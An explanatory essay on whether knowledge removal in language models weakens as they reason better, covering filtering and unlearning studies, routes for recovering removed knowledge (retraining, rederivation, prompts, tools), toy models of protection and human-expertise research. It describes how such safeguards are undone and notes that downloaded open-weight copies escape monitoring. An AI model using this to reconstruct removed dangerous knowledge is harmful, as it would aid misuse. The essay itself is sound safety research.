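# Does knowledge removal protect less as AI models reason better?

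## What knowledge removal is and how its protection is measured

Knowledge removal is any method meant to leave a language model without a chosen body of knowledge. Developers and safety researchers study it mainly as a guard against misuse. For example, a model without knowledge of how to make weapons should not be able to give anyone instructions for making them. Refusal training, by contrast, trains a model to decline dangerous requests but leaves the knowledge in place, so a cleverly worded prompt (a "jailbreak") can still bring it out. As models improve, however, they might be able to work out, look up or quickly relearn the missing knowledge.

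### How a model acquires knowledge, and how developers take it out

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. In pretraining, the long first stage of development, a training program runs billions or trillions of pieces of text through the network and adjusts the weights to make the text that actually comes next more probable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the stage that gives a model its broad base of information. According to *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), each training step that presents a fact raises the probability the model gives it, and the model partly forgets the fact over later steps. The model therefore retains facts that appear often in the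 data and often fails to retain rare ones. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples.

In data filtering, the developer deletes or masks material on a topic before or during training, so that the model never learns it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in, because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Medicine was the forget domain, the knowledge to remove, and biology was the retain domain, the knowledge to keep. A small classifier marked each token (a word or piece of a word) in a collection of educational web pages as medical or not. In one version, the training program ignored the marked tokens when it adjusted the weights, though the network could still read them as context. Another version replaced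 them with a blank placeholder, and a third removed whole medical documents. The largest filtered models, at 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical examination questions. Token-level filtering slightly lowered their performance in biology and had no measurable effect in other subjects.

Removing medical knowledge requires deciding what counts as medical. Rathi and Radford included virology and human physiology but not psychiatry or public health, and their classifier labeled only about 23% of the documents as free of medical tokens. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) targeted knowledge related to biological weapons with a blunter method. Its stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with that knowledge, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

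Unlearning starts from the other end, with a finished model, and changes it so that it no longer shows knowledge it had learned. The ideal is easy to state. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) calls it exact unlearning: train the model again from the beginning on everything except the forget data. That is data filtering done late, and it costs as much as a new model. Approximate methods instead continue training the old one, typically by minimising a sum

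F + λR

where F is a penalty for still knowing the forget data, R is a penalty for getting worse at everything else, and λ sets the balance between them. One widely used method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), pushes the network's internal activity on forget-domain text towards a random pattern while holding its activity on other text steady.

Much of this literature has a different purpose. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most unlearning requests concern particular passages, such as a private record or a copyrighted text, and a passage has clearer boundaries than a field of knowledge. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tester must ask for the same fact in many wordings before concluding that it is gone, and that the developer's choice of what to retain in effect determines what the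 model is supposed to forget. Another survey, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that most methods trade completeness and robustness against practicality.

A few methods fall between filtering and unlearning. For example, in *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) steer what a model learns from the biology content in Wikipedia into a reserved part of the network during training, then set the weights in that part to zero.

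### Four ways the gap can refill

Relearning restores the removed knowledge by training the model further. This requires access to the weights, so it matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor how customers use the model and cut off their access, but nobody can recall copies of the weights once they are public.

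A model can rederive removed knowledge from what it still knows, without any new material. Suppose a filter has removed medicine from a model but left microbiology. The model still knows that bacteria need a cell wall, that animal cells have none, and that a certain mould makes a substance that stops bacteria from building theirs. It could conclude that the substance might cure an infection, even though it has never read about antibiotics. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) raised this worry about censored training data and tested a harmless version, in which evidence about an unnamed city was spread across many training documents. The model could state that the city was Paris, with no examples in the prompt and no written-out reasoning. A model may therefore infer a missing fact without showing its reasoning, which makes rederivation harder to detect.

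In-context learning means using information supplied in the prompt, with no change to the weights, as when a user pastes in a chapter and asks questions about it. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post on the same experiments, reports that the filtered model answered nearly at chance from memory but nearly matched its unfiltered counterpart when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer. With tool use, the model fetches the material itself, for instance through a web search. O'Brien and colleagues remark that a person could run the same search without the model, so the model adds little. This is convincing when the answer is on one page, but less so when most of the work is knowing what to look for and combining information from many pages.

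General reasoning ability is skill at solving unfamiliar problems, as distinct from the stock of facts a model holds. It bears most directly on rederivation, and presumably helps a model use documents and tools as well. It is less closely related to relearning, because an attacker who retrains a model is putting the facts back and has less need for the model to reason well.

### What "a stronger model" can mean

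People call one model stronger than another when it has more parameters, when its developer used more computation to train it, or when it reasons better when answering. Training computation grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, and "scale" usually covers both size and computation. Scale does not include reasoning at answer time, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before giving its answer. Developers often train models specifically to do this well. Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from training after the pretraining stage and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from size alone.

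Model size, training length and reasoning at answer time affect knowledge removal by different mechanisms, so a result about one may not hold for another. Larger networks tend to learn more from each example, and Shilov and colleagues warn that even a small amount of mislabelled text might then be enough to teach a dangerous skill. Training any network for longer on imperfectly filtered data exposes it to more of the text that the filter missed. Better reasoning at answer time adds no facts, but it changes what the model can work out from the facts it has. For example, two copies of a model with identical weights have the same gaps in their knowledge, but if one can write ten pages of working and the other must reply in a single word, they may differ greatly in how much of the missing material they can reconstruct.

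The two main filtering experiments are sound for what they test, but neither varies reasoning. Rathi and Radford enlarged the network and the training text together, following a standard recipe for using computation efficiently, so their trend cannot be attributed to either alone. On the medical examinations, their models picked a letter without writing out any reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues kept all their models at 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of training text.

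### What the studies measure

The simplest measure is how well the model does on questions or text about the removed subject, called the forget domain. Many studies use WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that serves as a proxy for weapons-related expertise. A model can score points without this knowledge. Each question has four options, so blind guessing yields 25%, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer yields 46% on the biology part. They therefore excluded every question that three other models could guess from the options alone, which left 868.

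Small models fail these tests whether or not their training data was filtered, so Rathi and Radford measured those models by their loss, which is how badly a model predicts a sample of text. Their trend across model sizes therefore shows how well models predict medical articles, which is different from being able to treat a patient.

The protective gap is how much less likely a model is to complete a harmful task with the knowledge removed than the same model with it intact. A single model's score can't show what removal achieved, since the model may do badly simply because it is weak. Measuring the gap properly requires two models trained the same way, except that one's data is filtered. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained such pairs at Anthropic for *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, giving both models the same number of training examples. Accuracy on the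 harmful-knowledge questions fell 2.9 percentage points, from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8, which the paper reports as a relative drop of 33%. Both figures are correct, but neither is strictly a protective gap, because they measure how well the models answer questions rather than whether they can complete a task. The gap is narrow when a model is too weak to do the task even with the knowledge, and narrow again when it is capable enough to do the task without it.

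Compute slowdown is the ratio of a filtered model's training computation to the computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same score on the forget domain. Rathi and Radford measured a slowdown of over 7,000 for their largest models when they replaced medical tokens with placeholders, and about 30 when they dropped whole documents. Loss falls slowly as computation grows, so a moderate difference in loss can correspond to an enormous slowdown, and a slowdown of 7,000 does not mean a model is 7,000 times safer.

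Protection can be measured by how much retraining a model needs to match an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. In absolute terms, researchers count this retraining in steps or tokens. With a 254-million-parameter model, Shilov and colleagues needed 13 million tokens of biology to undo RMU and between 85 and 92 million to undo filtering. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens, and the models still had not caught up. EleutherAI calls this resistance to tampering, but does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited retraining on good data.

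The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in pretraining. The absolute number matters to an attacker who has to find the text and pay for the computation. The percentage is closer to a measure of how much the attacker saves by starting from someone else's model instead of training one from scratch.

These measures need not agree. The figures below are invented, for a small pair of twins and a large one.

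| | Small pair | Large pair |
|---|---|---|
| Success at a harmful task, knowledge intact | 20% | 90% |
| Success at the same task, knowledge removed | 5% | 60% |
| Protective gap | 15 points | 30 points |
| Compute slowdown | 50× | 500× |
| Pretraining text | 10 billion tokens | 1,000 billion tokens |
| Text needed for relearning | 100 million tokens | 1 billion tokens |
| Relearning as a share of pretraining | 1% | 0.1% |

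Removal lowers the success rate from 20% to 5% in the small pair and from 90% to 60% in the large pair. The protective gap therefore doubles, from 15 to 30 percentage points, but the large model with its knowledge removed is still twelve times as likely to succeed as the small one. Measured as a ratio, removal is weaker in the large pair, where it leaves two thirds of the former success rate, compared with a quarter in the small pair. Relearning takes ten times as much text in the large pair, but a tenth as much when measured as a share. Whether removal "protects less" in the larger model therefore depends on which row of the table is used. The gap is more useful to a developer deciding whether filtering is worth the trouble, while the 60% success rate matters more to someone worried about what a released model can do.

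Two measures move in opposite directions as model size increases in Rathi and Radford's series of real models, which runs from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Compute slowdown on medical text rises with size, so they conclude that filtering becomes more effective with scale. But the retraining needed to match the unfiltered model, as a share of pretraining, falls with size.

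## Why growing ability might weaken removal, and why it might not

The most natural objection to knowledge removal is that a clever enough model will work out for itself whatever its developer left out, and neither of Rathi and Radford's trends addresses this. Readers of the forum LessWrong raised the objection in comments on *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (O'Brien, 2026), his running page of notes, when he announced the *Deep Ignorance* experiments on the forum. One commenter pointed out that a filtered model might fail a question that names a dangerous device but still answer one that describes what the device has to do. The commenter thought the only ways to prevent this were to remove physics and chemistry altogether or to weaken the model's reasoning in general.

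With a few missing steps filled in, the argument is:

1. People worked out the dangerous knowledge once, so it is possible to work it out.
2. The knowledge that stays in the model holds traces of the knowledge that the developer removed.
3. The skills that would rebuild the missing knowledge from these traces are the skills that make a model useful, so developers will keep improving them.
4. Therefore a good enough reasoner can rebuild the knowledge, and removal protects less as models reason better.

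Another reader suggested that a model can't be very intelligent if it is so easily kept ignorant, since anyone who knows plenty of chemistry or biology should come up with the idea for a weapon without help. If so, removal worked well at 6.9 billion parameters partly because those models are weak. This is plausible, but finding a method that works is much harder than thinking of a weapon.

### Knowledge that reasoning can't supply

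People originally discovered the knowledge that the filter removes, but they usually did so through experiments as well as reasoning, and a model without tools can't run experiments.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, makes a general argument that thin evidence limits what anyone can deduce. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. titotal replies that two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about two trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder, so no amount of thought can separate the two forces in a video. Cavendish could measure the attraction between two balls only by building special apparatus, with a 160-kilogram ball and a cage to keep out the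 wind.

A filtered language model is in a much better position than this imaginary observer, and titotal grants that a real system would be far less constrained. The model's training data include Cavendish's result and many other experiments from every field that its developer didn't filter. So the protection from removal depends on which kind of knowledge is missing.

Removed knowledge is derivable if it follows from what the model still knows, and contingent if what the model still knows leaves several possibilities open and only observation can settle which is true. Measured values, names and the results of trial and error are mostly contingent. A model that had lost medicine but kept microbiology might rederive the idea of antibiotics, but not the dose a child tolerates, because doctors learned that by treating children. It also couldn't deduce the name "penicillin", though it doesn't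 need the name to reason about the cure. The distinction isn't sharp, since a model can estimate some measured values from theory or similar cases, and a rough value is sometimes enough.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people never fully write down. If the last designers died without passing it on, their successors would have to reinvent part of the work. MacKenzie and Spinardi also wrote in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

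The other episode is the Nth Country Experiment. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the Livermore Radiation Laboratory chose three physicists who were ignorant of the subject and asked them to produce a credible weapon design from unclassified sources. They succeeded. They produced only a paper design, not a weapon, but the case suggests that capable people can reconstruct a good part of a closely guarded secret from open science.

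The need for tacit knowledge is a weaker argument for removal than it looks. Nobody wrote this knowledge down, so a filter can't delete it and an unfiltered model lacks it too. That makes the task harder for both models but doesn't increase the difference between them.

Better reasoning also doesn't eliminate the need for experiments. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that when a model proposes a new molecule, someone often still has to run biochemical experiments and human trials to learn whether it helps or harms. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that even a "country of geniuses" would run into such limits, though he also found it implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. The need for experiments presumably makes removal more protective in some fields than in others. A model with the right tools can test a guess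 about software in seconds by running the program, whereas a laboratory may need several weeks to test a guess about a living organism.

*Safety Cases* (2024) opposes the forum argument most firmly. It argues that some strategies require specific facts, and that even a very capable system is unlikely to carry out those strategies without them. This is true of contingent facts the system has no way of obtaining, but not necessarily of facts it could derive. *Safety Cases* also proposes that developers keep checking whether a system has relearned the facts and erase them again if it has, so its plan doesn't rely on the system staying ignorant without further intervention.

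### Traces, and the skills that use them

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the claim about traces with a toy model that knows six features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. A thing with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and a big, striped thing that gallops is a zebra. If the developer removes "tiger" perfectly, the model still has "big" and "striped", because it needs them for zebras. A user can then describe a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even exact unlearning can't stop a model from doing this.

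In their example, however, the user supplies the definition, much as a user can paste a missing fact into the prompt of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. A model working alone would have to find the definition itself. Six features allow 64 combinations, and which of them are real animals is a contingent fact that the retained knowledge doesn't show. The traces make the missing concept, the tiger, easy to express, but they don't distinguish it from the other concepts the model could express with the same features.

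Real training text may contain hints that do identify the removed fact. In the city experiment of *Connecting the Dots*, the training documents gave only distances and directions between an unnamed place and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, with about 5,000 documents for each place. GPT-3.5 then named the right city 56% of the time. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. But GPT-3.5 was poor at combining several things it had inferred. After learning some simple arithmetic functions from examples, it beat the baseline by only 6% when it had to apply one function to the output of another, and by 20% when it had to add or subtract them. The researchers thought that models of the time were unlikely to infer dangerous knowledge this way, because the hints are messier and the reasoning is longer.

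*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a similar difference between models. GPT-4o could use facts it had learned about fictitious chatbots to infer which of them had produced a piece of text, at least for some behaviours, while the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability. Both comparisons suggest that stronger models are better at drawing conclusions from scattered evidence. They don't show whether size, training or reasoning is responsible, because the models differ in several ways.

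The claim that the skills a model needs to rebuild removed knowledge are the same skills that make it useful has two parts, one about knowledge and one about reasoning. *On excluding dangerous information from training*, a forum post that takes its examples from cybersecurity, argues that dangerous information is narrow and self-contained enough to leave out without losing much else. The filtering experiments support this for factual knowledge, since the filtered models lost little outside the forget domain. But those experiments separated only bodies of facts, so they don't show whether the ability to reason about a dangerous subject can be separated from the ability to reason about related subjects.

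That second separation looks much harder. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that harmful and harmless tasks share vocabulary and reasoning pathways, so crude unlearning also damages legitimate science. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowledge, which tends to be localised, from capabilities, which arise when many pieces of knowledge interact. A model might therefore recombine harmless knowledge into a capability that its developer thought was gone. They argue that this is possible but don't measure how often it happens. However, some of the skill involved may be specific to the removed field, such as a sense of which steps usually go wrong, and general reasoning may be a poor substitute for it. Research on human experts offers some evidence on this point.

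The forum argument therefore works for derivable knowledge, but a "good enough" reasoner could be next year's model or one that nobody ever builds. The commenter who raised the objection conceded that language models had so far been bad at this kind of innovation, but that was a judgement about the models of 2025 and may not hold for later ones. Deduction also takes time and computation, and each step is another chance to make a mistake. If the model writes out its reasoning on a company's servers, a monitor can watch for such deductions, but nobody monitors a downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

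### Why protection could hold for years and then fall quickly

A simple model shows how these considerations interact. It is illustrative, and none of its numbers are measurements.

Suppose a task needs m pieces of knowledge that the developer removed, and the AI refills each one with probability r, independently of the others. It then refills all of them with probability

r^m

For ten pieces, the chance is 0.1% at r = 0.5, 11% at r = 0.8, 35% at r = 0.9, and 60% at r = 0.95.

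An AI can become fairly good at refilling each piece and still usually fail the whole task, and then a little more improvement makes a large difference. When r, the chance of refilling any one piece, is 0.5, raising it by one percentage point adds about 0.02 points to the chance of refilling everything. When r is 0.9, the same improvement adds about 4 points. A developer who tested only complete tasks would see success stay below 3% while r climbed from 0.3 to 0.7, and might conclude that removal was still working. Testing the pieces separately would give an earlier warning.

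In practice, some pieces are harder to recover than others. Suppose the AI can derive nine of the ten, each with r = 0.99, but can only guess the tenth, a measured value, with r = 0.01. The chance of getting all ten is then below 1%, whereas ten equally hard pieces with the same average r, about 0.89, would give 32%. A single fact that can't be derived can therefore protect the whole task, if the task requires that fact. An attacker who finds it elsewhere undoes almost all of the protection.

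Errors may also be correlated. Perhaps all ten pieces depend on one central idea, so an AI that grasps it gets nearly everything right. Suppose that r is 0.9 for every piece in half of the attempts and 0.1 for every piece in the other half. The average is still 0.5, but the chance of refilling all ten rises from 0.1% to about 17%. If the pieces are always either all right or all wrong, the chance is 50%. With correlation this strong, protection weakens early and in step with r, instead of staying flat for a long stretch and then falling suddenly.

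Checking makes an even bigger difference. If the AI or its user can tell whether each piece is right, the AI can retry the wrong ones. Four independent tries at each piece raise the chance of getting it right from 50% to about 94%, and the chance of getting all ten right from 0.1% to 52%. If they can check only the finished whole, they need about 700 complete attempts for a 50% chance of success. Retrying helps only if the AI doesn't repeat the same misconception each time, and checking a contingent piece usually means running the experiment.

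### Where removal is worth most

Refilling the missing knowledge does not complete the task. Let g be the chance that the AI does everything else correctly, such as planning the work, using tools and recovering from mistakes. With its knowledge intact, the AI succeeds with probability g. After removal it succeeds with probability g × r^m. The protective gap is the difference:

g(1 − r^m)

The table compares three invented AIs on a task that needs five removed pieces.

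| | g | r | Success, knowledge intact | Success, knowledge removed | Protective gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.05 | 0.3 | 5% | 0.01% | 0.05 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.6 | 50% | 4% | 0.46 |
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.95 | 95% | 74% | 0.21 |

In percentage points, removal lowers the success rate most in the middling AI, which is competent enough to use the knowledge but not to rebuild it. The drop in the strong AI is less than half as large, though still four times the drop in the weak one. Relative to the original success rate, however, removal protects less as ability grows. The weak AI keeps 0.2% of its original success rate, the middling one 8% and the strong one 77%.

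The hump peaks at a higher level of ability when a task needs more of the removed knowledge, so such tasks stay protected up to a higher level of ability. If g and r stay equal as they rise, the gap is r − r^(m+1), which is widest when r^m = 1/(m + 1). This happens at r = 0.70 for five pieces and at r = 0.79 for ten.

O'Brien's change of mind fits the rising side of the hump. He had argued that a model adds little for an attacker who can already search, but in autumn 2026 he wrote that this argument had relied too much on the chatbots of summer 2025. Although he can program, he now gets enormous help from AI agents that automate his experiments around the clock. In the terms used here, g was low and has since risen, so both the danger and the potential value of removal are greater than before. This is one researcher's experience, in a field where the AI can easily check its guesses.

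*On excluding dangerous information from training* in effect assumes that g will rise well before r. It predicts that models will become dangerous before they can either look up the missing knowledge or reinvent it, so removal might buy time for safety work in between. Agents that run experiments for days make it harder to rely on models becoming dangerous before they can look the knowledge up.

The hump depends on several assumptions, most importantly that r eventually approaches 1. If contingent facts hold r at 0.6 while g reaches 0.95, the gap is 0.88 and should not shrink while r stays there. If r rises first, reaching 0.95 while g is still 0.5, the gap is only 0.11, and removal has little value at that stage. Some tasks may follow the first course and others the second, depending on how much of the missing knowledge a model can derive.

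The formula also assumes that the unfiltered AI knows all m pieces. A weak model may never have learned some of them, in which case removal does even less than the table shows. The formula assumes that removal leaves g unchanged, but a filter that damages neighbouring subjects lowers g, which widens the gap but makes the model less useful to legitimate users. It assumes that the missing pieces are essential, but Barez and colleagues warn that a model might reach the same harmful result by a different route. Finally, it ignores the user's expertise. An expert can supply some pieces, check others and do part of the remaining work, so the same filtered model may have a low r and g when a novice uses it and a high r and g when an expert does.

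## Knowledge and reasoning in human expert performance

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether experts do well because they know their field or because they have high general ability. This matters for knowledge removal because a model that reasons well but has a gap in its training is roughly like a clever novice. Several studies compare clever novices with less able people who know the subject well.

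### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed that general intelligence has two parts: fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar reasoning problems, and crystallized intelligence, what a person has built up through schooling and experience. Cattell's student John Horn later added other broad abilities and rejected the idea of a single general intelligence above them. *Horn & Cattell (1966)* (2025) reanalyzes one of their joint studies and gives results consistent with the current version of the theory, except that their single speed factor splits into two.

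Psychologists measure fluid intelligence with puzzles that require little prior learning. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, for example, the person chooses the missing piece that completes an abstract pattern. Cattell designed a test that he hoped would be free of cultural influence, although later researchers concluded that this is hard to achieve. Tests of crystallized intelligence typically ask about vocabulary or general knowledge.

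Fluid intelligence is the nearest human equivalent of general reasoning ability in a model. Crystallized intelligence is much broader than the knowledge a developer removes, since a model with medical knowledge filtered out keeps its vocabulary and its knowledge of history. Because it is so broad, researchers who study experts usually add a separate test of knowledge in the field. Some of the best-known studies measured ability with reading comprehension or vocabulary tests, which depend heavily on learning, so a finding that "ability" made no difference doesn't rule out an effect of fluid reasoning.

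### What a chess master sees

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed chess positions to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. On positions from the middle of real games, which had 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, playing strength made no difference, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

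So the master's memory wasn't unusually good in general. Chase and Simon's explanation is that he could hold only a handful of units in mind, like anyone else, but years of practice had taught him to see familiar groups of four or five pieces as single units. They tested just one player at each level, and later experiments mostly found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards. But the main result agrees with earlier work by Adriaan de Groot. He had also found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, but are better at thinking of the right ones to examine, while weaker players spend much of their time working out the consequences of bad moves.

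A count of missing facts leaves out this kind of knowledge. Players acquire it from many examples and can't fully write it down. A data filter deletes the examples along with the statements of fact, so a filtered model presumably loses the equivalent skill in the forget domain. It could still calculate, as a beginner can, but would waste effort on options an expert would never consider.

### Clever novices and less able experts

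Two studies of schoolchildren compared the effects of ability and knowledge. Recht and Leslie (1988), in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, gave a baseball quiz to all 624 seventh- and eighth-grade pupils at an American middle school. They then chose 64 to form four equal groups: good and poor readers who knew a lot about baseball, and good and poor readers who knew little. Each pupil read a 625-word account of half an inning and retold it, and Recht and Leslie counted how many of its 197 ideas the pupil recalled.

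Schneider, Körkel and Weinert (1989), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge and Memory Performance*, ran a similar study on football in West Germany. They grouped children in the third, fifth and seventh grades by football knowledge and verbal aptitude scores, and played them a recorded story about a match. In one of the two experiments, 185 children retold the story, which contained 36 ideas. The table gives the average number of ideas recalled. The football rows are for the seventh grade.

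| | Knew the sport well | Knew little about it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball, good readers | 131.5 | 68.4 | 63.1 |
| Baseball, poor readers | 113.8 | 48.4 | 65.4 |
| Football, high aptitude | 19.0 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| Football, low aptitude | 19.8 | 13.5 | 6.3 |

In both studies, the less able children who knew the sport recalled far more than the able children who didn't. The last column compares children of similar ability with and without the knowledge, which makes it a rough human counterpart of the protective gap. The difference is about the same at both levels of ability, so within the range of ability found in a school, being cleverer didn't reduce the disadvantage of not knowing the subject.

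Knowledge of baseball raised recall by about 2.3 standard deviations in Recht and Leslie's study. Good reading raised it by much less, about 19 ideas, or two thirds of a standard deviation. Recht and Leslie found no statistically significant effect of reading ability across their measures taken together, but this doesn't show that ability made no difference, because a study of 64 children can miss an effect of that size. *Some context on context* (2020), an essay on reading research, objects that many people know this small study only from simplified second-hand accounts.

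The football study is better evidence that ability added little. When Schneider and colleagues used the children's full range of scores instead of dividing them into groups, aptitude typically explained 1% to 3% of the variance in performance. Knowledge of football usually explained more than 25%, and 45% for seventh-graders retelling the story. Knowledge also mattered more than age. In *Expert Knowledge, General Abilities, and Text Processing*, Schneider, Körkel and Weinert report that third-graders who knew football recalled 54% of the story's ideas, compared with 42% for seventh-graders who didn't.

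The same chapter describes an easier version of the story, which spelled out what the original left children to infer. The novices recalled more of it than of the original, but the experts did about equally well on both. Part of the experts' advantage therefore came from filling gaps in the text. A writer could give novices some of that advantage by filling the gaps for them, and in-context learning helps a model in a similar way.

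### Where ability still matters

The football researchers also found tasks on which knowledge didn't make up for lower ability. Their larger experiment, with 576 children, used a story containing deliberate contradictions, such as a fast player who later became slow. A reader could notice some of these without knowing football. Among seventh-graders who knew the sport well, those with high aptitude found an average of 1.5 contradictions out of three, and those with low aptitude found 1.1. In *The Knowledge Base and Text Recall*, Schneider and Körkel (1989) retested 372 of the children a year later. Most of the original results held, but aptitude now had a larger effect than football knowledge on choosing the most important sentences and on picking the missing word in each sentence. Schneider and Körkel had added a nonverbal intelligence test to the verbal one, so their measure of aptitude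 was closer to fluid intelligence.

In *Expertise, aptitude, and strategic remembering* (Schneider and Bjorklund, 1992), younger children had to sort and remember items related to football. Low-IQ experts did as well as high-IQ novices, so knowledge compensated for lower ability. But high-IQ experts still did better than low-IQ experts.

The dispute among psychologists is therefore partly about what "compensate" means. On one view, ability matters less as knowledge grows, because experts can rely on what they know instead of working things out. Hambrick and Meinz discussed this in 2011 as the circumvention-of-limits hypothesis. On the other view, ability improves performance by about the same amount however much a person knows. A knowledgeable person of modest ability can beat a clever novice under both views, so that result isn't evidence for one over the other.

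Chess provides some of the best evidence for the circumvention view. Burgoyne and colleagues (2016) combined 19 studies and found an average correlation of 0.22 between cognitive ability and chess skill, so ability explained about 5% of the variance in skill. *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) reports, with corrected figures, that fluid intelligence correlated at 0.33 with skill among unranked players but only 0.10 among ranked ones. However, nearly all the ranked players were adults and nearly all the unranked ones were young, and the studies measured skill differently in the two groups, so either difference might explain the lower correlation among ranked players.

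The best evidence for the opposing view comes from studies that measured both ability and either knowledge or practice in the same people. Meinz and Hambrick (2010) asked pianists to sight-read unfamiliar music. Accumulated practice explained 45% of the variance in their performance, and working memory capacity, which is how much information a person can keep in mind while using it, explained another 7.4%. Working memory helped the pianists who had practised a lot about as much as those who had practised little. A study of 155 students who played poker found a similar pattern, with knowledge explaining about 36% of the variance and working memory about 7%. These studies are stronger evidence than the chess comparison because they directly tested whether ability helps less as practice or knowledge grows. But working memory is only one component of ability, and Hambrick and colleagues call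 the evidence from games and music inconclusive.

Their review also describes Masunaga and Horn's study of 263 players of the board game Go. Fluid intelligence had an average correlation of 0.27 with choosing good moves in positions the players hadn't seen before, and the correlation didn't clearly weaken between beginners and professionals. But fluid intelligence had almost no correlation with a player's rank. Hambrick and colleagues suggest that skilled players in real games can steer towards positions they know, where they have less need to reason from scratch.

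If so, reasoning matters most where experience gives no guidance, as when a filtered model works in its forget domain. Schneider and colleagues similarly expected general ability to matter more when the task is harder and people know less about it, and they hesitated to generalise from their football study because even third-graders found its story easy. Harmful tasks worth protecting against are presumably much harder than retelling a story, so the small effects of aptitude in these experiments may understate how much a filtered model would gain from better reasoning.

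### Ability as a way of acquiring knowledge

Studies of people at work suggest that ability also helps people acquire knowledge. *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance* (Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge, 1986) combined four studies with 1,474 people in jobs of intermediate complexity, who had two to three years of experience on average. Job knowledge was the strongest determinant of performance on a work sample, a test in which people carry out tasks from the job. General mental ability had a small direct effect on performance, but worked mainly by helping people acquire job knowledge.

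Hunter (1986), in *Cognitive Ability, Cognitive Aptitudes, Job Knowledge, and Job Performance*, reports that in civilian jobs ability has a correlation of 0.80 with job knowledge, which in turn has a correlation of 0.80 with performance. If ability helped only by increasing knowledge, its correlation with performance would be 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.64. Ree, Carretta and Teachout, in *A Path Model of U.S. Air Force Pilot Training and Its Antecedents*, found that ability affected flying performance only through job knowledge among 3,428 trainee pilots. *The Impact of Job Knowledge in the Cognitive Ability-Performance Relationship* reports a similar result for 200 students who ran a simulated truck-dispatching office.

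The exact correlations are somewhat uncertain. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, from SIOP, a professional society for workplace psychologists, reports that Sackett and colleagues (2022) re-examined the statistical corrections behind decades of such estimates. They concluded that structured interviews may predict job performance better than cognitive ability does. This casts more doubt on the size of ability's total effect than on the claim about how ability affects performance.

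If clever workers do well mainly because they learn the job faster, much of their advantage should depend on having something to learn from. By analogy, better reasoning might help a filtered model only modestly when it works from memory and much more when it can read about the missing subject. The analogy is loose because the workers in these studies had access to the knowledge they needed.

### Two cases of withheld knowledge

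In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, a government deliberately withheld knowledge of nuclear weapons design from newly qualified physicists at the Livermore laboratory. They were clever but new to the field, and they still produced a credible design from public sources. Unlike a schoolchild who knows nothing about baseball, they had advanced training in a neighbouring science, a library to search, and far more time than a reading test allows. They also knew from the start that a bomb could work, which the Manhattan Project scientists had to establish.

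For these reasons, their success can't show how much reasoning alone contributed. They learned some of what they needed from publications and worked out the rest, much as a filtered model with a search tool might. The experiment also didn't measure a protective gap, which would have required a similar group with access to the secret material. Secrecy may well have slowed the work or made the design worse, even though it didn't prevent success. With only one group, the experiment also can't show how well less able physicists would have done.

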